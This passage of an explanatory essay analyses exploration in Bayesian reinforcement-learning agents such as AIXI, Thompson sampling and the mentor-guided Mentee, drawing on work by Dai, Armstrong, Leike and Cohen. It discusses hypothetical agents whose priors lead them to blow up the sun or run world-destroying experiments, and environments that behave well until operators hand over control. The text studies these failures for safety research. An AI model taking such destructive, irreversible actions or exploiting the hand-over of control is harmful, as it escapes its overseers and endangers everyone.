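### Optimistic agents

In 2012, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed a different approach, an optimistic agent that acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its observations were true. If that hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for the right lever, the agent pulls it at the first step. The punishing environment's weight makes no difference, because the agent ignores how probable its hypotheses are.

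This works for a short list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. As long as the favourable hypothesis predicts correctly, the agent gets the reward it predicted, which is at least as much as the true environment allows. When a prediction fails, the agent crosses that hypothesis off the list. A list of 20 environments therefore allows at most 19 such failures.

AIXI's class contains every program, however, so for any action there is a program in which that action leads to a reward of 1 forever. An optimistic agent using this class would never run out of such programs to test, including ones that reward it for jumping off a cliff. Cohen and colleagues say that optimism achieves weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments. The designer has to decide which environments to leave out, which is another way of choosing a prior.

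### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The dogmatic agent would draw the punishing environment 91 per cent of the time and keep pulling the left lever. The other 9 per cent of the time, it would pull the right lever and discover its mistake. It would have a 61 per cent chance of doing so within ten draws and a 99 per cent chance within fifty.

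The table shows when each agent first pulls the right lever.

| Agent | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | never | never |
| BayesExp, threshold 1/√t | step 6 | about step 2.2 billion |
| Thompson sampling | 11th draw, on average | millionth draw, on average |
| Optimistic agent | step 1 | step 1 |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. The result holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one and any prior that gives each member a positive weight, with no condition on the horizon.

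Leike explains the idea for deterministic environments. Some hypotheses have a best policy that also does well in the true environment, so the agent loses little by drawing them. A hypothesis that overestimates the available reward soon disappoints the agent and loses its weight. The difficult ones underestimate the reward, as the punishing environment does, because the agent may see exactly what they predict for as long as it follows their advice. They are refuted when the agent draws a better hypothesis and earns more than they allow. The true environment never loses all its weight, so such draws keep happening. (Environments that involve chance need a different proof, because a bad reward may just be bad luck.)

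This guarantee allows large losses during exploration. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. AIXI with equal weights on the 1,000 possibilities and heavy discounting takes the 0.99 forever. Over 1,000 steps it loses 10 compared with someone who knows the best lever. Thompson sampling always draws a hypothesis in which one of the other levers is best, so it tries about 500 worthless levers on average and loses about 500, even if it draws again at every step. Its long-run guarantee is better than AIXI's, but few people would accept this loss to gain 0.01 per step.

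### A learning phase

In the 2015 discussion of Armstrong's example, the participant who disagreed with Dai about correct priors suggested leaving exploration to people. An AI would begin with a "pure learning" phase in which its operators force it to produce various outputs. In the dogmatic case, an operator could make the agent pull the right lever once. The participant argued that all universal priors should lead to the same result after a long enough phase, although an absurd prior would need an extremely long one.

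Leike gives some mathematical support for this. He explains that a Bayesian agent can learn enough to act optimally if a different policy has explored enough for it, even when the agent wouldn't have done so itself. He considers having the agent explore until some step and then switch to maximising reward. But to choose that step, the agent would have to check how close it was to the best value in the true environment, and it doesn't know what the true environment is.

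Dai asked the same question about the operators: how would they know that they had forced the agent to explore enough? He imagined a prior that gives a large weight to an environment exactly like our universe, except that lots of good things happen if someone blows up the sun. Suppose that ordinary life is worth 0.5 in both environments, and that blowing up the sun is worth 1 in Dai's environment and 0 in the ordinary one. An agent that gives Dai's environment 60 per cent of the weight values blowing up the sun at 0.6, so it would do so if it could. The operators can make it try every safe action for a century, but the results are the same in both environments, so the 60 per cent won't change. Only blowing up the sun, which the operators want to prevent, could refute the agent's belief.

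A similar problem could remain after training, even with the levers. An environment might punish no actions until the operators hand over control, and punish deviations only afterwards. Forced pulls during training would then give the agent no evidence about what happens later.

Dai concluded that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, and that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore wouldn't help enough. He allowed for a "semi-good" prior that reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration. A learning phase would then be useful, but as far as he knew, nobody had proposed such a prior.

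The other participant replied that even the right prior would need a learning phase, because the AI would start out unsure what the prior's formula implies. For example, the AI might need a long calculation to find out whether the formula gives the sun hypothesis a weight of one in a billion or 2 per cent. If it considers both results equally likely, it will act on a weight of about 1 per cent until it finishes the calculation.

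This is a good reason for an AI to think before it acts, since more calculation would correct the error and random actions might not. The participant had earlier suggested a "fetus" stage, in which an AI would learn mathematics without any outside input. Dai was sceptical, because people learn mathematics while dealing with the world, and he thought an agent that couldn't do both at once must have a faulty design. The participant wasn't sure that blocking the inputs was necessary, but pointed out that an AI is more fragile than a person in one respect, since it might modify itself in ways it can't undo.

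### A minimum rate of exploration

Armstrong was more hopeful about exploration. He pointed out that an exploring agent that survives will converge on the right environment whatever language defines its prior. Dai answered that such an agent could survive only where none of its actions could kill it, because it would eventually try everything. Armstrong accepted that a universal explorer would almost certainly kill itself, while the dogmatic AIXI would live for a long time with false beliefs. He thought the ideal would be to find the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs.

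Dai doubted that any such rate could be independent of the prior. Suppose two physical theories, P1 and P2, fit every observation so far, and an experiment would distinguish them but would destroy the universe if P1 is true. Let the future be worth 0.5 without the experiment and 0.8 if we run it and P2 turns out to be true. If P1 has probability p, running the experiment is worth

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.8

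| Probability of P1 | Value of running it | Value of not running it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | Don't run it |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.50 | Run it |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Run it |

The choice changes at p = 37.5 per cent. If the knowledge were worth less, so that success raised the value only to 0.501, the choice would change at about 0.2 per cent. Past observations can't determine p because both theories fit them equally well, so any difference between the theories' probabilities comes from the prior.

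Now suppose the agent runs the experiment each day with a fixed probability of 1 per cent. It then has a 97 per cent chance of running the experiment within a year, which is reckless if P1 has a probability of 50 per cent. If P1 has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the agent waits more than three months on average for no reason.

Armstrong answered that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, but that it might be easier to find a rate that works for ordinary priors than to be sure that ordinary priors lead to enough exploration. Dai objected that a prior can make an agent explore more after some observations than after others, which a single exploration rate can't do. Armstrong conceded that the two would differ in practice, and said that a rate would make the agent's behavior easier for people to predict. That helps someone supervising the agent, but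 it doesn't help with the physics experiment, where the agent must get one particular decision right.

### Mistakes that allow recovery

Exploration is much easier to justify if every mistake is temporary. One participant gave the example of DQN, Google's program that learned to play Atari games. Random moves did it no lasting harm because a new game followed each loss. Leike and colleagues make a similar assumption to prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. They assume that the environment is recoverable, which means that an agent can follow even the worst policy until step t, then switch to the best one, and expect to lose less and less value from the delay as t grows.

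Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the agent's discounting. Suppose a mistake leaves the agent ten steps away from the nearest reward. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent loses 99.9 per cent of the remaining value on the walk back, whenever this happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues mention another set of factors, e^(−√t)/√t, which make the agent more farsighted as it ages. With these factors, the agent loses about 39 per cent on the same walk at step 100 and about 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000.

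Without recoverability, we can infer little about safety from the long-run guarantees. The proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem about destroyed and incapacitated agents shows why a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't stop exploring. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button five times and never presses it again. Some program behaves exactly like the real world until the sixth press and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If that program were the true environment, the agent would miss this reward at every later step, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button, and keep trying anything else it gets endless opportunities to do.

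The theorem excludes environments with near-maximal reward, and for weakly optimal agents it covers only events that the agent has regular opportunities to cause. But Cohen and colleagues state that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and their own strongly optimal agent all end up destroyed or incapacitated, even in environments with near-maximal reward. One of these researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

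They also defend AIXI's tendency to stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50 per cent chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If a test at step 100 still gives nothing, the chance that the action will ever work is about 1 per cent, and another test is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops testing it, which seems sensible, though it will never find out if the action starts working at step 200.

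### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It starts with a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it acts like AIXI. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

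They tested Mentee in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a one in five chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Cohen and colleagues' earlier agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

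In the dogmatic case, Mentee would lose its false belief as soon as the mentor pulled the right lever. If the mentor always pulled the left one, Mentee might do the same forever without contradicting the theorem.

Dai's example of the sun is harder to handle. A sensible mentor never blows up the sun, so Mentee never sees evidence against the belief that blowing it up would be wonderful, and may act on that belief when it has control. This wouldn't violate the theorem, because the mentor could do no better than Mentee once the sun was gone. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

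Vanessa Kosoy has studied a more cautious agent, which takes an action in a situation only if it has seen its mentor do the same there. This would protect the sun. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. But the result requires a finite number of situations that the agent can recognise when they recur. Cohen and colleagues point out that the method can't be used in general environments, where every history is new.

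### Where each repair needs the other

An agent could combine the two repairs by exploring freely wherever mistakes are recoverable and relying on its prior everywhere else, but it would also need its prior to tell which mistakes are recoverable. The dogmatic agent is 91 per cent sure that pulling the right lever would do permanent harm, so under this rule it would never explore. The agent with the sun hypothesis expects to be better off without the sun, so it would see no harm to guard against.

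People can make this judgement for the agent, as the operators do in a learning phase and the mentor does for Mentee. They would pull the lever and leave the sun alone because they already consider the punishing environment and the sun hypothesis implausible. The agent then relies on their prior for the judgement that Dai wanted to build into its own. Because the agent learns from examples, nobody has to write their prior as a formula, but the examples don't cover what the agent should believe about actions that its teachers never take.

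An agent with a better prior still needs to explore, because nobody can specify or calculate such a prior exactly. If the prior is off by 20 bits about a harmless lever, an agent that never tests the lever can lose most of its reward forever, but a single pull would correct the error. The designer can therefore give harmless possibilities rough weights, as long as the agent tests them, and concentrate on hypotheses under which a disastrous action looks attractive.

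If the weights express how much the agent cares about each world, an operator who forces it to explore is replacing its concerns with her own. The dogmatic agent refuses to pull the right lever because it cares most about the world where pulling it would be a disaster. Forcing the pull shows the agent that its actions affect the ordinary world, and from then on it acts for the benefit of that world. But the agent had made no mistake before the pull that evidence could correct.
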